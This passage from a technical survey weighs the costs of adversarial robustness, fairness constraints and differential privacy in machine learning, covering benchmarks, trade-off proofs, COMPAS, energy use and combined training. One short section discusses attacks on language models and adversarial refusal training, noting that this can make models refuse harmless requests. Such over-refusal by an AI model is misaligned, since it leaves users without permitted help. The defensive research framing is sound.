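In April 2026, this model still held first place for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. Second place went to a modified copy of the same model, whose robust accuracy was 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% under a stronger attack. The CIFAR-100 leader is a 2023 model with 42.7% robust accuracy, trained with 50 million generated images. The 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the ranking all date from 2018 to 2024, which also suggests that progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed.

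*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.6% on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training. Its model uses randomness when classifying an image, so the attack has to average over many tries. The main ranking uses a different test, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Generating images for training also takes computation. Debenedetti and colleagues left this out because they considered it negligible, and with a million images used for up to 400 epochs, it probably was. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million different images, each only once or twice. Their generators took about 20 steps per image, with at least one forward pass per step, for a total of at least 6 billion passes. Training the classifier on 500 million images took the equivalent of 13.5 billion passes through the classifier. If a pass through the generator takes as much computation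 as one through the classifier, generating the images adds at least 44% to the total. If it takes a tenth as much, it adds about 4%. Other developers can reuse the images, which spreads this computation over more models.

Pan and Yao also warn that using hundreds of millions of generated images makes the distinction between training and test data less clear. Some of the gain in robust accuracy may therefore be specific to the benchmark.

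### Language models

Bartoldson and colleagues worry that if CIFAR-10 is this hard, making large general-purpose models robust may be impractical or even impossible. For language models, the attack is also harder to compute. PGD changes each pixel slightly, but words can't be changed that way, so an attack on the text has to try replacements and run the model on each candidate. If a search takes 100 rounds with 200 candidates each, altering one prompt takes 20,000 forward passes, or about 6,700 times the computation of an ordinary training step.

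Developers can avoid this search by altering the model's internal representations instead of the text. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and every layer computes a new list from the previous one. These numbers can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. With ten attack steps, the overhead factor is again between 7.7 and 11. Starting the attack in a later layer can lower the factor, because the program doesn't have to rerun the earlier layers. Starting halfway through the network would reduce it to about 4.5.

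The factor applies only to the part of training that includes the attack. If a developer adds the attack during a final stage that normally uses 0.1% of the total computation, and that stage then takes ten times as much, the total rises by 0.9%. Adversarial training can therefore be practical for a language model even though applying the same factor to all of its training would take too much computation.

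This shortcut may change the model's internal numbers in ways that no text a user could type would produce. Training may then protect the model against impossible inputs and miss some possible ones, so developers still need to test it with attacks on real text. Training a model to refuse harmful requests under attack can also make it refuse harmless ones. Mixing in ordinary examples can limit this, but each example adds three units of computation. A fair measurement would therefore include the model's ordinary abilities and its refusals of harmless requests along with the training time.

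## Is the accuracy lost to adversarial robustness unavoidable?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD was 7.9 points less accurate on unaltered images than the same kind of network with ordinary training. Researchers have proved that a loss is unavoidable for some kinds of data, but their proofs don't cover photographs. On CIFAR-10, the loss has shrunk as developers used more data and larger networks.

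### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has two kinds of features:

- One reliable feature equals the class with probability p, say 95%, and has the opposite sign otherwise.
- Each of d weak features equals the class times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

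Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise, leaving a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. Training for accuracy alone favors the weak features because the reliable one is right only 95% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 (2η) can shift the mean of each weak feature, measured in the direction of the correct class, from 0.03 to −0.03. This reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to 0.1%. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

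Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

against attacks of size 2η or more. Here δ is the error rate, not the privacy parameter. With p = 95%, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% has at most 19%.

The limit comes from the 5% of examples whose reliable feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least four-fifths of them right, which it can do only by relying on the weak features over the reliable one. But an attacker who shifts the weak features can make any of the other 95% look exactly like one of these cases from the opposite class. The classifier then follows the weak features again and gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, or 19% of all examples. More data can't help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built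 from the exact probabilities.

Real images may contain weak features too. Tsipras and colleagues found that, after ordinary training, simple linear classifiers for MNIST gave some weight even to pixels barely related to the digit. After adversarial training, they gave those pixels no weight.

### Distances between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that the classes in real image datasets are too far apart for such an attack. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one color value, on a scale from 0 to 1, where the common limit of 8/255 is 0.031.

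| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Usual attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet (some ImageNet classes) | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

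If all classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each image to the class that contains the nearest image is perfectly accurate. It also withstands any change smaller than r, because the changed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, over three times the usual attack limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification.

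The distances alone don't justify that conclusion, because examples from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Among 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, any two will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attack limit is 0.06. Yet no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on new examples from that task. When examples have thousands of features, they can be far apart even if their classes overlap.

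The rule also needs every possible image of each class, which no developer has. With only the training images, it becomes nearest-neighbor classification, which can mislabel a new photograph of a cat because the closest training photograph shows a truck. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, not everything a classifier might encounter.

Their training runs show the same difficulty. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached about 93% robust accuracy on the training images but only 43.5% on the test images, so much of this robustness didn't carry over to new images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped. With one TRADES setting on SVHN, it raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%, so at least part of the loss was avoidable.

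### The need for more examples

An accurate and robust classifier may exist but require more training data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes whose examples scatter around opposite centers in d dimensions. At the noise level they chose, one training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. Reaching 99% robust accuracy against attacks of a fixed size takes a number of examples that grows roughly with √d, whatever the training method. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 color values, √d is about 55.

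A classifier trained on few examples has a small random error in its estimate of each feature. These errors mostly cancel out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can shift every feature in the direction that makes its error harmful, so that the errors add up.

The number of training examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always +1 or −1. The classifier can undo a small attack on these features by rounding each one to the nearer value, so a single example is again enough. This may be why robustness is easier on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white.

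In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) doubt that a shortage of data is the main problem. They proved that, under a standard assumption about the data, a fairly small number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier if one exists. This number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles it. But checking all the candidates could take impractically long.

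### The need for larger networks

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a minimum size for robust networks. Let L be the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. A robust network needs a small L. For a network with p parameters that closely fits n noisy examples in d dimensions, they proved that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

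L ≥ √(nd/p)

About n parameters are enough to fit the examples, but keeping L near 1 takes about n × d.

In the proof, the probability that a given function fits all n noisy labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²), which is tiny when L is small. A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. They call the estimate highly speculative, partly because nobody knows the right value of d, the effective dimension of the data. An ImageNet picture has about 200,000 color values, but they vary in far fewer independent ways.

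The result assumes that the network fits the training labels more closely than their noise justifies, so stopping training earlier may avoid the limit. It also assumes isoperimetry, meaning that the output of any smooth function is rarely far from its average. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption, but its limit for general bounded data is only √(n/p), without the factor d. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves that the full limit still holds for data with more extreme values if the network is not too large for the dataset. For much larger networks, it shows only that robustness requires at least about n × √d parameters. Peter also cites a type of model that remains fragile at any size.

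### The need for impossible amounts of computation

It may also be impossible to train a robust classifier in any reasonable time. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses cryptography to construct a classification task with this problem. One class consists of random strings of bits, and the other of strings from a generator whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know two secret prime numbers.

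A classifier with the primes built in can separate the classes quickly, even after large changes to the strings. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient training algorithm that lacks the primes can do much better than guessing. The researchers then add one feature that reveals the label but that an attacker can overwrite with a small change. Ordinary training easily reaches high clean accuracy, but robust accuracy stays near 50%, even though a classifier with high clean and robust accuracy exists.

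Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn had earlier reached a similar result without cryptography, but only for algorithms that learn from averages over the data. These include SGD and most other common methods.

Both results show that a robust classifier can exist even when there is no practical way to train it. They don't show that this is true for image classification, because photographs don't contain secret keys and people recognize them despite small changes.

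### Which of these costs would be inherent

The loss of clean accuracy itself is inherent only in Tsipras and colleagues' example, and even there it depends on the attack size. If the attacker can change each feature by only 0.01 instead of 0.06, the classifier that averages the weak features still has 97.7% robust accuracy.

The extra data in Schmidt and colleagues' model and the extra parameters in Bubeck and Sellke's are also inherent requirements, but a developer who can meet them need not lose accuracy. If a hospital has a fixed number of scans and needs more, it loses accuracy or robustness. The cryptographic barrier would be inherent in practice, because no realistic improvement in chips or software overcomes it.

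If none of these limits applies to photographs at the usual attack sizes, the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, and better ones could remove it.

### How the gap has changed

Robust and clean accuracy have both risen on CIFAR-10, so models had not already reached a limit like the one Tsipras and colleagues proved, where further gains in robust accuracy would lower clean accuracy. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the best robust accuracy rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. According to *VanillaBench*, the average clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models rose from 87.1% among those published in 2018 to 91.4% among those published in 2024. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024.

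More training data explains much of the progress on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network entirely on generated images, and it reached 93.3% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy. Their best model, which was larger and used more images, did slightly better on both. These results fit the explanations based on data and network size, though better training methods also contributed.

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* compared 186 robust models from the RobustBench ranking with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model in each category and the average loss of clean accuracy compared with ordinary networks of identical design.

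| Dataset and attack limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model | Average loss, same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per color value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per color value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per color value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

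All four leading models use the same modification after training. The first did worse under a stronger attack, so the robust accuracies reported for the other three may also be too high.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training. The best ordinary models often have different designs, and some were trained on far more data. The published accuracies for ordinary networks of the same design come from other training programs, usually without the generated images that helped the robust models. A fair test would require training ordinary and robust versions of the same network on the same images.

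Researchers are still trying to reduce the trade-off. *Robust Alignment* (2026), for example, reports a higher average of clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 than nine earlier methods.

Some loss of robust accuracy at 8/255 is probably unavoidable, because the attack can change what a small picture shows. Of the altered images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid, 39% led both the network and most of the people who viewed them to the same wrong answer. An attack within the limit can therefore make a horse look like another animal to a person, even though the photographs in the dataset differ from each other by much more than the limit. Such images limit robust accuracy, but they lower clean accuracy only if similarly ambiguous pictures also occur naturally.

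### Training on web-scale data

Most of these models learned a fixed set of classes from one dataset. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training from the start to a version of CLIP, the model that links images and text, using about a billion web images. The table compares the resulting model, ΔCLIP, with OpenAI's ordinary CLIP. Neither model was trained specifically for these tests.

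| Test | Ordinary CLIP | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 76.6% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet, attacked with a limit of 4/255 | 0% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renderings) | 89.1% | 91.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 61.0% | 68.3% |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 71.7% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to fool classifiers) | 77.5% | 46.1% |

Wang and colleagues describe the loss of clean performance as small or absent, but ΔCLIP is larger and was trained on different data, which may hide a loss. The data may also explain some of its poor results, since OpenCLIP, an ordinary model trained on another web dataset, scored only 46.5% on ImageNet-A.

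The same paper makes a closer comparison between OpenAI's CLIP and TeCoA, which is CLIP fine-tuned with adversarial training on ImageNet alone. With a limit of 4/255, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures fell only from 75.5% to 74.9%, but accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 70.8% to 19.8%. A developer who tests a robust model only on the dataset used for fine-tuning could miss most of the lost accuracy.

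### Cases in which robustness improves accuracy

Adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly on MNIST. The altered images act as extra training examples and teach the network to ignore changes that don't matter. With more data, the benefit disappeared, and adversarial training then lowered clean accuracy.

On the full MNIST dataset, Yang and colleagues found no loss of clean accuracy with a suitable training method. After ordinary training, their larger network had 99.5% clean accuracy and 86.0% robust accuracy. With TRADES, it had 99.6% clean accuracy and 98.7% robust accuracy.

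The trade-off also reverses in some tests of image similarity, where a model has to pick which of two pictures looks more like a third. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning improved both clean and robust accuracy in these tests. This is probably because such training suppresses details that people don't notice, and the tests are scored against human judgments.

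### Attack size and type

Defending against larger changes to the input lowers clean accuracy more. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with a fast single-step method, at several limits on the size of the change. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack at the same limit used in training.

| Limit per color value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
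|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.0% | 76.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 42.4% |
| 12/255 | 71.1% | 32.1% |

The usual limit of 8/255 is a benchmark convention. A developer who expects only smaller changes can choose a lower limit and keep more clean accuracy.

Training against one type of change may leave a model open to others. The two common limits on an attacker's changes to a CIFAR-10 image each allow some changes that the other forbids. The first lets the attacker change each of the image's 3,072 color values by up to 8/255. Changing all of them by that much makes a total change of about 1.7, measured as the square root of the summed squares, which is far above the second limit, a total of 0.5. But an attacker under the second limit can put all of that 0.5 into one color value, changing it about 16 times as much as the first limit allows.

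*Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points between types of attack for ten robust CIFAR-10 models, but its list of models contains citation errors, so the exact figure needs confirmation. Training data also matter. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models with the same design but different training data, and their weaknesses differed from one type of attack to another.

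## What does fairness cost, and do the three guarantees work against one another?

A developer who wants a fair model may have to give up one fairness criterion to satisfy another, and may also have to accept some loss of accuracy. The conflict between criteria is mathematical, so no method can avoid it. The loss of accuracy depends on the data and the criterion, and is sometimes too small to measure.

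### Conflicts between criteria

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, because one equation links four quantities in every group:

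FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV is the precision, the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. FNR is the miss rate, the share of reoffenders rated low-risk, and FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk.

Suppose a score has a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rates are 50% and 20%:

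| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

In the COMPAS data, which cover 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, the equation would give a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

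Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff. They required calibration within each group, equal average scores for the two groups' reoffenders, and equal average scores for the two groups' non-reoffenders. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A score that nearly meets them must be close to one of those two cases. The proof doesn't depend on how the score is produced, so it also applies to a judge's estimates.

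This conflict is inherent, but more accurate predictions reduce it. With a precision of 98% and a miss rate of 2%, the false positive rates in the example would be 2% and 0.5%. Faster chips don't help unless the data contain enough information for such predictions.

### Accuracy under a fairness constraint

A fairness constraint rules out some models, so it can lower the best achievable accuracy but never raise it. The size of the loss depends on the criterion. A perfect model for the two groups above would satisfy equal error rates, but meeting demographic parity would require it to make errors. If it rated 30% of each group high risk, it would have to give 200 reoffenders in one group a low rating and 100 non-reoffenders in the other a high one. That is 300 errors among 2,000 people, or 15%, and using a different percentage for both groups wouldn't reduce the total.

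In this argument, accuracy means agreement with the labels in the data, which may be wrong. Data on reoffending usually record new arrests, not new crimes. If police catch most reoffenders in one neighborhood and few in another, a fairness constraint could lower accuracy on the arrest records while making the model better at predicting crime.

The argument also concerns the best possible model, which training rarely finds. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) found that some fairness methods produced models that were more accurate on test data than the same kind of model trained in the ordinary way. They suggest that the extra computation these methods used may have helped. They also cite studies in which fairness constraints helped models cope with mislabeled data or differences between the training and test data.

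In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) measured how much accuracy is lost by making models fairer in programs that can help only a limited number of people. They worked with the responsible agencies to study mental health outreach to people released from jail in Kansas, housing inspections in San Jose and dropout prevention in El Salvador. They also used public data to study a hypothetical program to support school crowdfunding requests.

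In each program, a model ranked the candidates by risk and the program selected those at the top of the list, such as the first 500 people in Kansas. The researchers measured accuracy as precision among those selected, and fairness as equal recall, meaning that the program reaches the same share of people in need in every group. Without adjustment, recall in Kansas was 50% higher for white people than for others. In El Salvador, the difference in recall between students who were old for their grade and other students reached 250%.

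Rodolfa and colleagues then chose a separate score threshold for each group, keeping the length of the list the same. They set the thresholds on data from one period and tested them on a later one. The separate thresholds greatly reduced the differences in recall, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any program. The p-values for the changes were between 0.47 and 0.84. High p-values alone can't rule out a loss of precision, but the small changes are good evidence that any loss was negligible in these programs.

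Rodolfa and colleagues think the short lists may explain this. Near the top of a ranking, most candidates just above and just below the threshold are real cases, so swapping a few from one group for a few from another hardly changes precision. They expect larger losses in programs that can help more people, or when the model predicts much less well for one group.

Other studies did find a trade-off. Cruz and Hardt tested models on five tasks using US census data, such as predicting income. Their fairness criterion was that both error rates be equal across four racial groups. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 percentage points between groups in one of its error rates, and closing the gap lowered accuracy. When they included only the two largest groups, the gap was 16 points.

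Equalizing both error rates is harder than equalizing recall. Lowering the threshold for a group always raises its recall, but also produces more false positives. If a model predicts less well for one group, no threshold can make both of that group's error rates as low as those of the other groups. The developer then has to make predictions worse for the other groups, sometimes by making some of their decisions at random. Better data on the poorly predicted group would avoid this, but may be expensive to collect.

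### Computation and energy for fairness

Setting thresholds after training takes very little computation, because the developer only has to sort the model's scores in each group and solve a small optimization problem. Reweighting changes how much each training example counts and then trains the model once, as usual. Constrained training can take much longer. A common method, exponentiated gradient, repeatedly trains a model, measures the fairness gap and increases the penalty for the errors that cause it. The final classifier makes each prediction with a model picked at random from these rounds.

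Cruz and Hardt found that exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long as ordinary training. To test whether it was worth the time, they trained 1,000 models on each census dataset, using ordinary training and several fairness methods. They first reset each model's thresholds for accuracy alone, a step they call unprocessing, to find the model with the best underlying scores. They then adjusted only that model's thresholds to reach different levels of fairness. On all five datasets, the adjusted model matched or beat every other model.

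This is strong evidence for adjusting thresholds but weaker evidence for ordinary training, because on three of the five datasets the model with the best scores had used a fairness method before or during training. The study covers only tabular data, and separate thresholds require the operator to know each person's group. A newer comparison, *Different Horses for Different Courses*, reports that most fairness methods perform about equally well after tuning, which also favors the simpler ones.

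Almost no one has measured the energy that fairness methods use. De Martino, Voria and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Bias Mitigation Algorithms*, ran 3,360 experiments with four kinds of small tabular model and estimated the energy with CodeCarbon. The table gives the average energy per training run, in joules, for some of the methods.

| Method | Adult (census income) | Mep15 (health care) | Statlog (credit) | COMPAS |
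|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 280 | 95 | 30 | 34 |
| Reweighting | 270 | 83 | 33 | 35 |
| Grid search (tries many penalties) | 1,000 | 640 | 140 | 200 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 5,300 | 4,400 | 1,500 | 530 |

Reweighting used about as much energy as ordinary training, while exponentiated gradient used 16 to 50 times as much. Three other methods often used less than ordinary training, probably because they trained a simpler model.

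Using more energy did not reliably make the models fairer. On the Adult dataset, ordinary training left a recall gap of 17 percentage points between groups. Reweighting cut it to 0.2 points and exponentiated gradient to 7, while grid search widened it to 32. For demographic parity, exponentiated gradient cut the gap from 22 points to 1, while reweighting cut it only to 16. De Martino and colleagues also found that the fairness methods generally lowered accuracy, but their comparison excluded threshold adjustment because it doesn't affect training.

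Even the largest figure in the table, 5,300 joules, is only 1.5 watt-hours. The factors would matter for a large neural network, but there is little evidence for networks of that size. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* reports only emissions, calculated from running time and the chip's rated power. Its whole project took about 990 GPU hours, although one FairCLIP run took less than half an hour. Testing and tuning a fairness method can therefore use far more energy than the final training run.

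### Private training and small groups

Differential privacy often reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) reports larger losses for darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and rare species in wildlife photographs. In federated learning, accuracy fell more for users with large vocabularies. Classes that the non-private model already predicted badly tended to lose the most accuracy.

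One cause is clipping, which shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length. Suppose a batch has 900 examples from a large group and 100 from a small one. The model already does well on the large group, so that group's gradients have a length of 0.5, while the small group's have a length of 4. If the gradients within each group point the same way, they add up to 450 for the large group and 400 for the small one. Clipping at a length of 1 leaves the large group's total at 450 but cuts the small group's to 100. The small group's share of the total falls from 47% to 18%, so the model learns less from the group it does worse on.

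Noise makes the problem worse because its size doesn't depend on which group a gradient comes from. In this batch, clipping limits the large group's contribution to 900 and the small group's to 100. Noise with a length of 90 would be a tenth of the large group's maximum but nine-tenths of the small group's.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derived an upper limit on a group's loss that includes both effects. For a network of fixed size, the part caused by privacy noise is proportional to

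σ / (γ · Λ · u)

where σ is the noise level, γ the group's share of the data, Λ a factor that falls as clipping becomes more severe, and u the strength of the features that identify the class. Halving a group's share of the data doubles this part of the limit. The result is for a small network and artificial data, and a real network's loss may be well below the limit.

Training with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) doesn't always reduce accuracy most for small groups. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one experiment in which accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for well-represented classes and 68 for a rare one. But in two other datasets, including Adult, the minority group did not always lose more. In one case, men lost more accuracy, although the model trained without privacy was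 less accurate for women. *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (Parsarad and Wagner, 2025) found that DP-SGD generally narrowed the gap between popular and less popular items. The narrower gap may not help anyone, because noise can spread recommendations more evenly just by making them more random.

A developer can reduce the unequal effect by setting a higher clipping limit for the group with larger gradients, but the noise must then be large enough to hide contributions up to that limit. *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, cites results in which another private training method, PATE, had a less unequal effect than DP-SGD at similar privacy levels. PATE trains many models on separate parts of the data and uses their noisy votes to label examples for a final model.

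Pretraining on public data also reduces both the accuracy loss and the side effects of private training, according to Xu and Chen, who cite the 2023 study by Berrada and colleagues, *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. A pretrained model starts with a lower loss and needs fewer noisy steps. But the benefit may shrink when the private data differ from the public data. In Xu and Chen's experiments, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 91% on CIFAR-10 after private fine-tuning, but only 37% on pictures rotated by 67.5 degrees. They give no result for ordinary fine-tuning on the rotated pictures, so privacy may not explain the whole drop.

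### Fair sharing of privacy risk

A private model has the same ε for everyone, but it may still reveal more about some groups than others. Naidu (2026), in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, argues that a group with a higher risk of exposure should receive more benefit in return. Naidu measures a group's risk by its overfitting gap, the difference between the model's accuracy on the group's training examples and on its test examples. A wide gap makes it easier to tell who was in the training data. The proposed fairness measure is

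share of favorable predictions / overfitting gap

and a model is fair if this ratio is the same for every group. It can satisfy this criterion and demographic parity together only if the overfitting gaps are also equal.

In tests on Adult, the groups came closest to demographic parity at ε = 5 and ε = 10, but their new ratios were closest without private training. This may be because Naidu compares groups by subtracting one ratio from the other. Suppose two groups receive favorable predictions 30% and 20% of the time, with overfitting gaps of 4 and 2 points. Their ratios are 7.5 and 10, a difference of 2.5. If private training halves both overfitting gaps, the difference doubles to 5, although both groups are safer and their ratios are still in the same proportion.

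The COMPAS result is more informative. Black defendants had both a higher risk of exposure and worse predictions, and demographic parity did not reveal the difference in exposure.

Fairness methods can weaken privacy. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality* (Cresswell, 2025) cites evidence that they make models memorize more examples from small groups. This fits Feldman's argument that models often have to memorize rare cases. Differential privacy still limits the leakage if the privacy accounting includes the fairness method. Even thresholds set after training use some of the privacy budget if the developer chooses them using private records.

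### Adversarial training, fairness and leakage

Adversarial training can also affect groups unequally. According to Cresswell, several studies found that it widens accuracy gaps between classes, partly because some classes are harder to tell apart. A fairness method may then make a small group easier to attack by moving the model's decision boundary closer to that group's examples. But Cresswell also cites a study in which carefully chosen methods improved both fairness and robustness.

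Training for robustness can strengthen or weaken privacy. In experiments by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 93% of training images and 43.5% of test images when the images were altered to fool it. Suppose an attacker guesses that an image was in the training data if the model classifies the altered version correctly, and that it wasn't otherwise. If half the images came from the training data, the attacker would be right about 75% of the time. For an ordinary model with 100% accuracy on training images and 95% on test images, the same method applied to unaltered images would be right only about 52% of the time.

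Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, give another reason to expect more leakage. A robust model relies more on visible features, which an attacker can turn back into a recognizable face. The researchers studied attacks that reconstruct faces from a face-recognition model. Among existing defenses, each one-point reduction in successful reconstructions came with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the size of the change to the image. When the researchers reversed adversarial training, so that the model relied on patterns people can't see, the share of reconstructions that a separate network matched to the right person fell from 84% to 6.5%.

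Reconstructing a face is different from finding out whether a particular photograph was in the training data. Torp and colleagues also trained models on randomly assigned labels, which forced the models to memorize every image, and the reconstruction attack failed.

Adversarial training could reduce leakage when it improves accuracy on new data, as it did on MNIST when training data were scarce. If training accuracy stays the same, this narrows the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data, which an attacker can exploit. This inference is based on accuracy figures, not on measurements of leakage.

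Differential privacy does not make a model robust, because it limits the effect of changing a training record, not of changing an input to the finished model. In Xu and Chen's experiments, a private CIFAR-10 model had 58% clean accuracy and 3% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Their theory suggests that private training may even reduce robustness, because the noise added during training makes the network respond to patterns unrelated to the classes.

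### The cost of combining guarantees

When a developer combines private and adversarial training, the added computation per step should mostly add up rather than multiply. PGD uses the gradient for each image's pixels, which is already separate for every image. Only the final update of the parameters needs clipping and noise. The privacy guarantee still holds, because the attack on an image depends only on that image and the current parameters. If private training alone has an overhead factor of f, then combining it with K attack steps gives a factor of

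(2K + 3f) / 3

With ten attack steps and f = 3.5, this is about 10, whereas multiplying the separate factors of 7.7 and 3.5 would give 27. The real figure could be above 10 if private training leaves too little memory to attack many images at once.

The computation needed for robustness grows with the number of training examples. If private training needs 20 times as many examples to recover its accuracy, robust training has to generate attacks on all of them. Combining the two would take about 200 times the computation of ordinary training, compared with 70 times for private training alone.

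Adjusting thresholds would add almost nothing to this total, but constrained training could multiply it again by repeating the whole run. Each repetition would also use more of the privacy budget, so keeping the total ε fixed would require more noise in every run.

Accuracy losses are harder to predict. They may overlap if privacy and robustness both make the model fail on the same rare examples, or grow if the noise added for privacy makes adversarial training less effective. *PrivacyBench* doesn't help here because its combined runs failed to produce useful models. *The Cost of Trust in Machine Learning* (Allouah, 2025) found that privacy can hinder robustness, but it uses "robustness" to mean resistance to malicious participants or training data.

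More training data can reduce the losses from both privacy and robustness, so part of the cost of collecting it is shared. It also helps small groups if enough of the new data come from them. Privacy and robustness conflict over network size, because private training on a fixed amount of computation works better with smaller networks, while robustness often requires larger ones.

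## Which costs remain after the model is deployed?

DP-SGD and adversarial training change the values of a network's parameters but not its architecture, so a query to the protected model takes as much computation as a query to an ordinary model of the same size. The operator still has to accept lower accuracy, perhaps a different model size, and the same training overhead each time the model is retrained. Other methods protect each answer separately, so their overhead grows with the number of queries.

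### Errors, model size and retraining

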